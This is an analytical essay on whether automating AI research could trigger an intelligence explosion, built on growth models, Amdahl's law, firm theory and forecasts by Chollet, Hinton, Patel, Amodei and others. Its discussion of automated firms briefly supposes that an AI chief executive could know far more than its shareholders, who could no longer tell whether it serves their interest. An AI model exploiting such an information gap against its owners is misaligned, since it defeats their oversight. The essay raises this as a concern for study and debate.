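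Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have access to computers but not to new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that AI research might then go 50 times faster, because the researchers would still have to wait for their programs to run. This bottleneck would remove 95 percent of the speedup, but the remainder would still be large enough to fit a decade of progress into about ten weeks. He guesses that the reverse change, computers a thousand times faster with researchers thinking at their normal pace, would speed up progress at most fivefold. He has no measurements to support either guess.

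In his essay, Chollet also argued that most of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He wrote that a gifted child who grew up in the jungle would never learn to read, and he expected a superhuman brain in a human body to achieve little more than a clever person does. He also objected, in another part of the AI Podcast interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky answers the point about books and tools by arguing that an AI can use them too, probably faster than people can. His favorite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself.

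Go is an unusually favorable case. The program had the complete rules, so it could play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything outside the computer, and every game ended with a clear winner. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes a similar advantage for current systems in mathematics and programming, where they can generate their own training material because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Self-play can't show whether a new battery electrolyte works.

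Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that missing data would slow AI progress but argues that progress would still accelerate. If every new kind of AI arrives without training data suited to it, each step takes longer by roughly the same proportion. Suppose successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If gathering data doubles those times, the steps take 24, 12 and 6 months, and each is still half as long as the one before.

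The conclusion depends on the delay shrinking along with everything else. If each step also needs six months to collect data from the physical world, however capable the system is, the same steps take 18, 12 and 9 months, and no later step can take less than six months. Data that AI can generate for itself fits Forethought's assumption better than data from laboratories or hospitals.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between Chollet's and Yudkowsky's on his blog, Windows on Theory. He agreed with Chollet that exceptional intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence on history. But he thought that simulating even average people, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would speed up discovery. He also disputed Chollet's claim that scientific progress is linear, arguing that it has been accelerating because scientists build better tools. He expects better tools to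 contribute more in future than simulated people.

Long training is the only limit Chollet described that is clearly specific to humans. Divided information, the depletion of easy discoveries and the rising cost of experiments would affect any research system. Chollet also predicted that a rapidly improving system would provoke reactions that hold it back, but that depends on what other people decide. He never estimated how much each limit slows research, so we can't tell from his argument whether removing the human limit would double the pace of science or multiply it by fifty.

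The dispute continued in 2026 with data from AI companies. Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Chollet would expect this increase.

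The nonprofit METR concluded that by October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports doubts about this, including that Anthropic removed much of the data from the public report and that its spending on computing has grown even faster than its models have improved. A doubling contradicts the strictest reading of Chollet, that the pace never changes, but not his weaker claim that speedups run into new limits.

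### Knowledge that dies with its owner

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, starts with how brains and computers store knowledge. Manufacturers use a lot of energy and precision to make every digital chip behave the same way. A model therefore gives the same results on any of these chips and can outlast any one machine, which is why Hinton calls it immortal in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

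Human knowledge is mortal because it depends on connections that suit one particular brain. A complete list of one person's connection strengths would be of no use in someone else's head. Engineers could build computers on the same principle, using low-power analog chips and fitting each model to the quirks of its own hardware. According to *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), such "mortal computation" could save a great deal of energy, but its users could no longer copy a program to millions of devices.

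When an analog computer's hardware fails, its knowledge is lost. A new analog computer could learn from an old one only by imitating its outputs, which is a form of *distillation*. Hinton compares this to education, a slow and painful process. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he describes how identical digital copies can instead share changes to their weights. Each copy studies different data and calculates how its weights should change, and then all of them apply the average change. If three copies calculate changes of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 to a certain weight, each copy raises that weight by 0.1. The copies stay identical, and each benefits from data that only the others have seen.

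Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits in this way. In his talks he has compared this with roughly 100 bits for a sentence. The figure for a sentence is reasonable, since people's guesses at English text imply 1.2 to 1.4 bits a character, which gives about 100 bits for a sentence of 80 characters. One exchange between copies would then carry as many bits as ten billion sentences. A person speaking at 39 bits a second would need about 800 years without a break to convey that many bits, while a one-gigabit internet connection could carry them in 17 minutes.

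This comparison uses two different measures, however. The 100 bits count only what a reader couldn't have predicted, while the trillion bits count storage space. Suppose a copy reads a 3,000-character page, which contains about 4,000 bits by the first measure, and then updates its weights. All trillion weights may change, but a second copy with the same starting weights and training procedure could compute the same change from the page alone. The update therefore can't contain more than about 4,000 bits of new information about the world, however much space it takes up. The copy would have to read about 250 million such pages before its update could contain a trillion bits of it.

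The main saving is in computation. A thousand copies can each train on a thousandth of a library and pool the resulting changes, so that all of them benefit from the whole collection without repeating each other's training. People who want the same benefit must each read the whole library, however quickly they get the books.

Averaging also works better for knowledge that most copies acquire than for knowledge that only one acquires. If most copies find a certain approach to proofs useful, their changes point in the same direction and averaging preserves them. If one copy in a thousand discovers that the battery company's electrolyte is contaminated, plain averaging shrinks its change to a thousandth of its original size. The operator could give that change extra weight, but only after recognizing that it mattered, and by then it would be simpler to send the other copies a one-line message.

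Hinton uses pooling to explain how chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini could learn thousands of times more than any one person. That learning happened in training, but copies at work usually have fixed weights, so they have no changes to average. For Hinton's advantage to apply to a team of AI researchers, the copies would have to keep updating their weights as they work and pool the changes before they drift too far apart to combine. Hinton shows that digital systems can share learning in a way that people can't, but experiments are needed to find out how well this works while the systems are doing research.

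### A company staffed by copies

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, draws some of the boldest conclusions from these advantages. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, he imagines a company in which AI systems do every job, including management. He assumes these systems can do almost anything a person can, so the essay isn't about current models.

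Such a company could copy its best engineer as often as it could pay for the computing. Because all the copies would share the cost of training, it would be worth giving them far more expertise than any person could acquire, such as the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. The company could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. If it copied the agents' contexts along with their weights, it would avoid the kind of loss that Jaravel and colleagues found among inventors whose collaborators died.

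Patel uses Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as his example. Pichai can't oversee about 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on about 30,000 middle managers and the reports they filter for him. An AI version of Pichai could do all those management jobs, review each piece of code and answer each customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would create specialized copies of itself and learn from them through summaries, shared internal states (*latent communication*) or direct edits to its weights. Patel expects this to almost eliminate miscommunication.

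Patel also expects companies to evolve in a way they can't today. He takes this idea from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent corporations don't multiply until their descendants run everything. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied, so even a company's own culture tends to decay. The owner of an automated company could copy all of it, change one department, and keep whichever version did better. Each trial would still have to last until customers had responded.

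Patel gives a 25 percent chance that his essay roughly describes how companies of this kind will work, much lower than his examples might suggest. He is enthusiastic about lossless communication, but says in a footnote that firms may prefer their AI systems to exchange discrete tokens, though not necessarily words, because compressing a finding into a few symbols forces the sender to work out what is important about it.

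The footnote weakens the argument more than its placement suggests. If compression is useful, then human organizations benefit from losing some of the information that their reports leave out. A manager who received the full internal state of every subordinate would still have to find the contaminated electrolyte among everything else the subordinates had noticed that day.

### Coase, Hayek and the person on the spot

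Patel expects automated companies to grow much larger than today's, based on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. In 1937 Coase argued that companies exist because buying everything on the market is costly, since buyers have to find suppliers, negotiate terms and write contracts. A company avoids these costs by employing people who follow instructions, but it has to pay for management. It grows until organizing one more task internally costs as much as buying the result from somebody else.

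Perfectly coordinated copies would make management cheaper, which favors larger companies. But AI could also make it cheaper to buy from other companies. An AI purchasing agent could compare ten thousand suppliers and negotiate with all of them in an afternoon, and the company might then buy parts it used to make. In Coase's theory, the size of companies depends on which cost falls further, and Patel discusses only the cost of management.

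He does recognize another limit on size. A company needs an outside test of whether its internal plans succeed, and profits and losses provide one. A giant company that does everything for itself has fewer such tests, so its plans could drift from what customers want without anyone noticing.

Friedrich Hayek made a broader case against central control in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that a planning board could never get the information that some economists thought would let it run an economy efficiently. Much of that information concerns particular circumstances, such as which truck is about to travel half empty or which warehouse has surplus stock. The people on the spot know these things but often can't fully explain them, and they would act too late if they had to report them and wait for orders.

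Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both parts of this case. It can turn local know-how into data that a company can move, and it lets headquarters process far more of that data. To work out what follows, they model a company with a headquarters and several local managers, such as a café chain, and ask who should own the cafés.

A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighborhood likes, because she can keep using that knowledge if she falls out with the chain. If headquarters owns the café, her knowledge is worth little without the café, so she makes less effort. The advantage of central ownership is that headquarters can make all the cafés work together. As long as local knowledge stays in the managers' heads, headquarters can't coordinate the cafés alone, and local ownership does better in the model, as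 Hayek would have expected. Once that knowledge can be transferred, the better form of ownership depends on how large the benefits of managers' extra effort and of central coordination are.

Let *m* be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and *a* the share of her value that she could produce on her own. There are *n* managers, and headquarters can keep track of *K* of them. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to be better when

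*m* > (*n*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1))

Suppose a hundred cafés have managers who could each produce half their value alone. If headquarters can keep track of only ten, coordination has to multiply the value of their effort by about 15 before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all hundred, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. Central ownership can also be better below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

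The model treats *K* as a number that AI simply raises. Patel's example suggests how far it would have to rise. If each of the 30,000 copies of Pichai produced a million tokens of records a day, the total would be 30 billion. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say a recent model can consider between 200,000 and a million tokens at once. The central copy could read one manager's records in full, or a very short summary of everyone's. It could divide the reading among assistants, but they would have to decide what to pass on, which used to be the middle managers' job. Training the central model on all 30 billion tokens would avoid the limit on context, but would introduce the uncertainties of updating weights.

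Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find some support for their view in retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give out free samples, and one of its founders said managers were there to carry out the plan. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of US retail sales and employment fell from about half to about a third.

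These examples show that information technology can move decisions to the center when a company repeats the same task in many places and can measure the results hourly. Research is less repetitive, and a laboratory's most valuable local knowledge is often something its members have just noticed and not yet recorded. AI could help by recording more, but it can't transmit an observation that no person or instrument has made.

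Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge several reasons for keeping decisions local even in an economy that AI runs entirely. Signals take time to travel, which matters for a trading program that reacts in milliseconds and for a rover on Mars that can't wait minutes for instructions. Rare situations leave little data to learn from. Nobody can write rules for every contingency, so a local system may need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect such cases to shrink as a share of the economy as AI improves. That forecast is plausible for shops, but it depends on how much of the relevant knowledge can be captured by sensors and records, and they assume the answer in their model.

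### Same weights, different aims

Human organizations also lose effort because their members want different things. A manager may enlarge her department to get promoted, even if the company would do better with a smaller one. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*, where "agent" means anyone who acts on another's behalf. Patel believes this problem would disappear inside an automated company, because copies of one mind would all pursue the company's interests.

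AI copies would lack some human motives. A copy needs no salary and has no family to support or career to protect. But what a copy tries to achieve depends on its instructions and context as well as its weights. If a battery maker and a car maker use copies of the same model to negotiate a contract, the battery maker's copy will push for a higher price and the car maker's for a lower one. Sharing weights may help each copy predict the other's next offer, but it won't make the two companies want the same price.

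The same can happen within one company, sometimes on purpose. The battery maker might tell one copy to finish a design by June and another to look for safety defects. Each would have reason to obstruct the other, and the company would want that, because a safety reviewer with the same priorities as the design team would catch fewer defects. But because the copies have identical weights, the reviewer may miss any kind of fault that the designer tends to overlook.

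Automation could also worsen conflicts of interest at the top of a company. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that an AI chief executive would know nearly everything about the company while its shareholders would know no more than they do today, so they would find it harder than ever to tell whether the AI was acting in their interest. Patel's hypothetical company would therefore move the principal-agent problem from between managers and staff to between the company and its owners.

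Competing companies would still keep secrets. Patel expects that once anyone can copy skilled labor, a company's main protection will be its data and industry-specific knowledge. If so, companies will have more reason to withhold what they learn than the British laser laboratories did. Information might move freely among a million copies in one company but not reach another company working on the same problem.

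Governments have conflicting interests as well. Hinton suggests that digital minds should be less prone to religion and war than people, because they are immortal and did not evolve. Even if he is right about their own inclinations, two rival states could give copies of the same model opposing orders. Governments can also deliberately divide information by law. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention privacy rules and requirements to keep data within a country, which can prevent a company from pooling all its information, and competition law, which can prevent companies from merging.

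### Limits that intelligence alone does not remove

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a middle position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He rejected both the view that such a system would transform the world within days and the view that it would add little. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or field, and Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence, where the answer depends on what else is in short supply.

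He listed five possible limits on what AI can do. Cells take time to grow and people take time to respond, however fast an AI runs. Some questions can't be answered without more data. Particle physicists, for example, need results from more powerful accelerators to choose between theories. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even an extremely capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change are also constraints. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

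Most of these limits come from the steps a problem requires, and only the constraints from people come from other people and their rules. The list leaves out Chollet's long training, since copying removes it, and the effort of keeping a large group informed. Amodei allowed that his copies could work together much as people do, but he didn't count coordination among the main limits. That omission is significant if millions of copies have separate contexts, because Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge would then arise inside the datacenter as well as outside it.

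Amodei expected several of these limits to loosen with time, because a clever enough researcher can design experiments with fewer steps, replace some animal tests with simulations, or build better instruments to collect missing data. He was less hopeful about constraints that people impose, and gave nuclear power as an example of a technology that fear and regulation have held back. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes improving models from getting society to use them, and suggests that better capabilities may do less to remove barriers to use than people often assume.

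Amodei's forecast for biology suggests how much he thought these limits would slow AI down. He predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, a speedup of about ten times. That only matches the lower end of the speed advantage he gave to a single copy, even though his imaginary country has millions of them. He reached the tenfold figure by judgment rather than calculation, and someone who expected clinical trials to stay as slow as they are now could reasonably choose a much lower one.

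## Growth models with more researchers and faster ones

Amodei's tenfold estimate for biology was one person's judgment of how much a very large, fast research workforce could achieve. Growth models split this kind of estimate into parts, with separate numbers for how much extra researchers help and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists developed these models to explain why economies grow, and forecasters now use them to estimate how fast AI would improve if AI systems did the research.

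Most of them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

*A* is the level of technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it for AI as algorithmic efficiency, so *A* doubles when better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given ability. *L* is the number of researchers working at once, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

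The parallelization exponent is λ. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2<sup>λ</sup>, which is about 1.7 if λ is 0.75. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that the same researchers achieve halves each time the technology doubles. Bloom and colleagues measured this decline in research productivity.

Technology grows at a steady rate only if the growing workforce exactly makes up for the harder ideas, which requires

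λ × growth rate of *L* = β × growth rate of *A*

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this condition to the whole economy. Research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.25 percent. If λ is 0.75, then β has to be 2.4, because 0.75 × 4 and 2.4 × 1.25 both equal 3. But if λ is 0.4, the same data give a β of 1.28. Historical growth rates determine only the ratio between the two exponents, so forecasters have to estimate λ some other way or assume a value.

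### What human estimates of λ include

Suppose the battery company increases its staff from 100 chemists to 200, and progress less than doubles. Some of the new chemists may be repeating their colleagues' experiments. Everyone may be spending more time in meetings. If the company hired the best candidates first, the second hundred are probably less able than the first. An estimate of λ based on headcount and results combines all these effects.

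Copies of a model don't get less able as their number grows, since the thousandth has the same weights as the first, so that part of the human penalty disappears. Communication takes less effort because new copies need no training, but their contexts still diverge as they work. Duplication could get worse, because copies with identical weights may tend to have the same ideas. The λ for copies could therefore be higher or lower than for people, and we can't determine which from human data.

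λ may also change as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide. The rest would be harder to share, so λ would fall. A λ estimated from thousands of people might then badly overstate what a million AI copies could do.

### Fifty times more workers or fifty times the speed

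A λ of 0.4 is among the lowest values that forecasters consider. At that value, 50 times as many workers count as 50<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 4.8, times as many, compared with about 19 times as many at a λ of 0.75.

If the existing workers instead think and talk 50 times faster, everything they do takes a fiftieth of the time, including their meetings and duplicated work. Purely cognitive research therefore speeds up 50 times, whatever the value of λ.

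Few projects are purely cognitive. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the resulting limit in 1967, when he considered how much faster a program could run on many processors if part of it had to run in sequence. If *p* is the share of the time that someone can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A battery project might last 100 weeks, with 10 of them spent waiting for cells to charge and discharge. Researchers who think 50 times faster would reduce the other 90 weeks to 1.8, so the project would take 11.8 weeks, a speedup of about 8.5 times. Even infinitely fast researchers would need 10 weeks, so the speedup cannot exceed tenfold.

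At that point extra workers add little. If the company also had 50 times as many of these fast researchers, with λ at 0.4, the thinking would take less than half a week, but the whole project would still take 10.4 weeks, for a speedup of 9.6. The only way to do much better is to shorten the tests or run them at the same time as other work.

### How many copies could run, and how fast

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading AI developer's current computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as they do now. The leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues also calculate that, after full automation, efficiency improvements at the current pace would multiply the AI workforce by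 100 within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

The estimate depends on a system that doesn't exist yet. Chan and colleagues themselves report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

An estimate in "researcher equivalents" also doesn't specify the number of copies, because one copy that works 50 times faster than a person can count as 50 people. One group of forecasters proposed 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which is 10 million equivalents. Their speed estimate includes a factor of 3 because AI systems can work around the clock, plus some allowance for better coordination, so the thinking itself would be at most about 17 times faster than a person's.

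Current models produce text at speeds in this range. Someone speaking at 160 words a minute produces about 3.5 tokens a second. Ali and colleagues list 30 to 200 tokens a second for ordinary graphics chips, which is about 9 to 57 times as fast. The comparison is crude because models often write out long chains of reasoning that an expert would skip.

The forecasters assume that an H100 chip takes a fifth of a second to do one second of human-level thought. Their 200,000 fast copies would then occupy two million of these chips, which could instead run 10 million copies at human speed. With a λ of 0.4, the 10 million slower copies would do cognitive work about 23 times faster than a company of 4,000 human researchers, and the 200,000 fast ones about 240 times faster. The calculation treats number and speed as freely exchangeable, which memory limits on real chips prevent, but it suggests that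 a low λ is a strong reason to use chips to run copies faster rather than to run more of them.

### Three imaginary companies

The same forecasters used these figures in a 2025 thought experiment about "slow corporations". *NormalCorp* resembles a leading AI company of the near future and has 4,000 researchers and engineers. *SlowCorp* has the same total amount of computing but only a week to use it, compared with NormalCorp's year, and only 800 staff, none of them better than NormalCorp's median employee. *AutomatedCorp* has 200,000 world-class researchers who think 50 times faster than people, so each calendar year gives them 50 years of working time.

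The forecasters guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working time by the same factor of 50 and increases the workforce even more. They conclude that AutomatedCorp should be at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times.

Someone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why today's human pace is special. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could have the same argument about whether researchers as fast as humans would help them much. Unless we have a specific reason to think that returns to speed run out near the human level, the thought experiment suggests that speeding researchers up and slowing them down would have effects of similar size.

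One critic thought a factor of 10 was more likely than a factor of 20. The critic argued that a thousand research groups might reach the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that deciding who should work on what may get harder faster than the number of groups grows. One of the forecasters replied that even with a λ of 0.4, 50 times more workers would count as about 5 times more, and λ would not affect the 50-fold speed.

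That is a good answer to the problem of duplicated insights, but the critic also pointed out that some steps take a fixed time however many people or computers a company has. By Amdahl's law, a 20-fold speedup is possible only if less than 5 percent of today's project time is waiting that nobody can shorten. AI research may not meet that condition. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. They mention possible workarounds, such as improving one model repeatedly after its initial training, but say it is unclear how much these can help.

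Another critic disputed the symmetry, arguing that SlowCorp would do terribly partly because AI companies have built their methods around a particular mix of staff and computing. SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100 chips for each researcher and no time for a normal training run, which takes longer than a week. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp that had always worked under these constraints. That company would have developed shorter training runs and automated much of the tuning, and it's very hard to guess how fast it would be.

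The forecasters note that AI researchers have adapted to about a ten-million-fold increase in computing since 2012. The critic replied that this took more than a decade, and that the field changed as computing grew. AutomatedCorp would also start with methods designed for human researchers, although its staff could rethink them in much less calendar time.

Much of this disagreement is about how much discoveries depend on earlier ones. If each discovery depends on a long chain of earlier ones, adding workers helps little, and faster workers still have to wait for every experiment in the chain. If there are many routes to the same result, a company with enough workers can avoid any slow step by taking another route. Someone suggested comparing these possibilities by modelling research as a network of dependent steps. The forecasters doubted that such a simple model would teach them more than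 looking at how much AI research is already done in parallel.

### When AI can do only some of the tasks

AutomatedCorp has no human researchers, but for some time AI may do only part of the work. Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden of knowledge, models this case in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He divides research into many tasks and uses a parameter θ to describe how strongly a poorly performed task holds back the rest.

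When θ is 1, total output is an ordinary average, so an enormous improvement in one task produces an enormous improvement overall. When θ is −1, total output is a harmonic mean, which depends much more on the weakest tasks. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and one improves without limit, their harmonic mean never rises above 2.

In an earlier study, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was negative in every field and typically about −1. They compared teams of people with different abilities, so applying their estimate to AI assumes that weak tasks hold back AI systems as much as they hold back people.

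With θ at −1 and AI infinitely good at everything it does, the most that research could speed up per dollar spent is

maximum speedup = 1 / (ρ × labor share)<sup>2</sup>

Here ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do, and the labor share is the part of research spending that now goes to people, about two thirds. If machines become infinitely productive but take over no new tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of at most 2.25. That limit rises to 4 if they also take over a quarter of the human tasks, 9 if they take over half, and 225 if they take over 90 percent, so most of the potential gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

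Jones's limits are higher than Amdahl's. If people still do the work that accounts for a tenth of research spending, Jones's formula allows a 100-fold speedup, while Amdahl's law allows only a tenfold one when a tenth of the time can't shrink. Jones assumes that the laboratory can spend the money it saves on more people for the remaining tasks, and that twice as many people get twice as much done on each task. That may be reasonable for reading X-ray images, but hiring more technicians won't make a six-month battery test finish in three. Jones's limits are therefore probably too high for fields with long experiments.

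The history of computing supports Jones's general point. He notes that his computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up by nearly as much. He expects AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design far more than drug development or particle physics, because nearly all the work in the first two is thinking.

People may also remain involved because they decide what the research is for. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a job as a series of *E* decisions. For some fraction ν of these, the agent can't infer what the person in charge wants, so she has to tell it. She also has to divide up the work, check the results and correct errors, and Liang assumes that each of these takes effort in proportion to the size of the job:

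human effort = (ν + other costs per decision) × *E*

Suppose 10 percent of decisions are new to the agent and other human effort adds 5 percent. A job with 1,000 decisions then takes 150 units of human effort, and one with 2,000 takes 300. A better agent reduces the 15 percent, but human effort still doubles when the job doubles, until the agent needs no help at all. If people can't delegate these decisions, their own time limits how many agents they can use.

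Liang acknowledges that the proportional result is largely built into the assumptions, and the simulations only confirm the arithmetic. The result is most likely to fail if agents learn continually. An agent that kept learning a chemist's preferences as it worked would need to ask her less and less often, so her effort could grow much more slowly than the size of the job. The bottleneck is a case of divided information, since one person knows the aims and the agent does the work. It would not limit agents that chose their own aims, but Liang leaves such agents out of the model.

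### When software progress would accelerate

Full automation could create a feedback loop, because AI researchers would improve the software they run on. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether this loop could keep accelerating without additional computer chips.

More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies. If running efficiency improves in step with *A*, the number of AI researchers is *cA*, where *c* depends on the fixed stock of chips. Putting this into the progress equation in place of *L* gives

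growth rate of *A* = δ*c*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>(λ − β)</sup>

If λ is larger than β, each improvement adds enough researchers to more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find, and growth speeds up. If λ is smaller, growth slows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses the same condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, where growth accelerates when *r* is above 1.

Eth and Davidson can find *r* without knowing λ and β separately, because the steady-growth condition implies that *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. In this model, the loop accelerates if software has been improving faster than research effort has been growing.

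Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between studies that found about eight months for training a model and about four for running one. If research effort doubled every nine months, *r* would be 1.5. They measure effort by the number of human researchers and conclude that software has probably been improving faster than that number has grown, so the condition is likely to hold.

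But the evidence is weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, finds that estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall both above and below 1. Chan and colleagues report that the central values of these estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Ho and Whitfill warn that counts of papers miss ideas borrowed from other fields, and that figures from a single company leave out research done elsewhere.

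Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared. The group includes Eth and Davidson, so the calculation is not an independent check on their conclusion.

The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace also depends on λ itself. An *r* of 2 could mean a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, or a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.2. If software efficiency initially doubles every six months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 16 months in the first case and 39 months in the second. Poor coordination could therefore more than double the time people have to prepare, even when it doesn't prevent an explosion.

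A lower λ for copies could also prevent an explosion. The estimates of *r* come from human researchers, so they include the human λ. If *r* is 1.5 for people and λ is a third lower for copies, *r* falls to 1 and growth stops accelerating. If λ is higher for copies, because adding them doesn't lower average talent, an explosion becomes more likely.

The equation also assumes that better software allows more copies to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that make AI systems more capable from those that let them run on less compute. Efficiency gains act like population growth among AI researchers. Without them, the number of copies on a fixed stock of chips stays constant, and in that model a constant population can't sustain exponential growth.

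### Evidence on the feedback loop in 2026

AI systems already do part of the research at AI companies, so the loop should already be operating, at least weakly. Cunningham and colleagues measure its strength by multiplying two effects, that of better algorithms on how capable models are and that of more capable models on the search for better algorithms. Progress accelerates without more people or computing only if this product exceeds β. In the fully automated case above, the product is λ, so this is the same condition that Eth and Davidson use.

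To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how capable AI models are. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. The gain has been rising recently, so they don't rule out that it will reach 15 percent soon.

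Both numbers are rough. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, said in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, what they spend on staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

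The gain per point could also fall again. If agents write code quickly but still need people to choose the experiments, those people will eventually limit progress. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments would have a similar effect. A loop that exceeds the threshold for a year might therefore produce a burst of progress and then slow down.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

All these versions of the progress equation assume that λ is constant, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether the company is going from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. Phil Trammell is the head of economics at the research organization Epoch AI and one of Cunningham's co-authors.

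His example is a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because somebody has to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. An accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes at once, but without one, most of a large enough team would have nothing useful to do.

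Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology*, which lets people or machines divide research, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Either this technology or the supply of researchers and equipment, whichever is scarcer, then limits useful research effort. Suppose an AI company can run a million copies but keep only 10,000 of them busy with work that doesn't overlap. A second million copies would add nothing, and λ has in effect fallen to zero. Software for coordinating teams of agents, which Anthropic and others are developing, might let the company keep 50,000 copies busy instead.

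What happens after automation depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the ceiling makes no difference, and the usual models are right about whether progress explodes.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

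The historical data used to estimate *r* don't distinguish between these cases. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so the ceiling would have had little effect on the data. The data are still useful if they show that software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, because his model then also predicts no explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

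Two things set the ceiling in AI research. The first is that some of an experiment's calculations have to run in sequence, so adding chips allows more experiments but doesn't shorten any of them. This limit comes from the problem itself, and only faster chips or better methods can ease it. The second is that information is divided among researchers, so they have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and move to the most promising projects.

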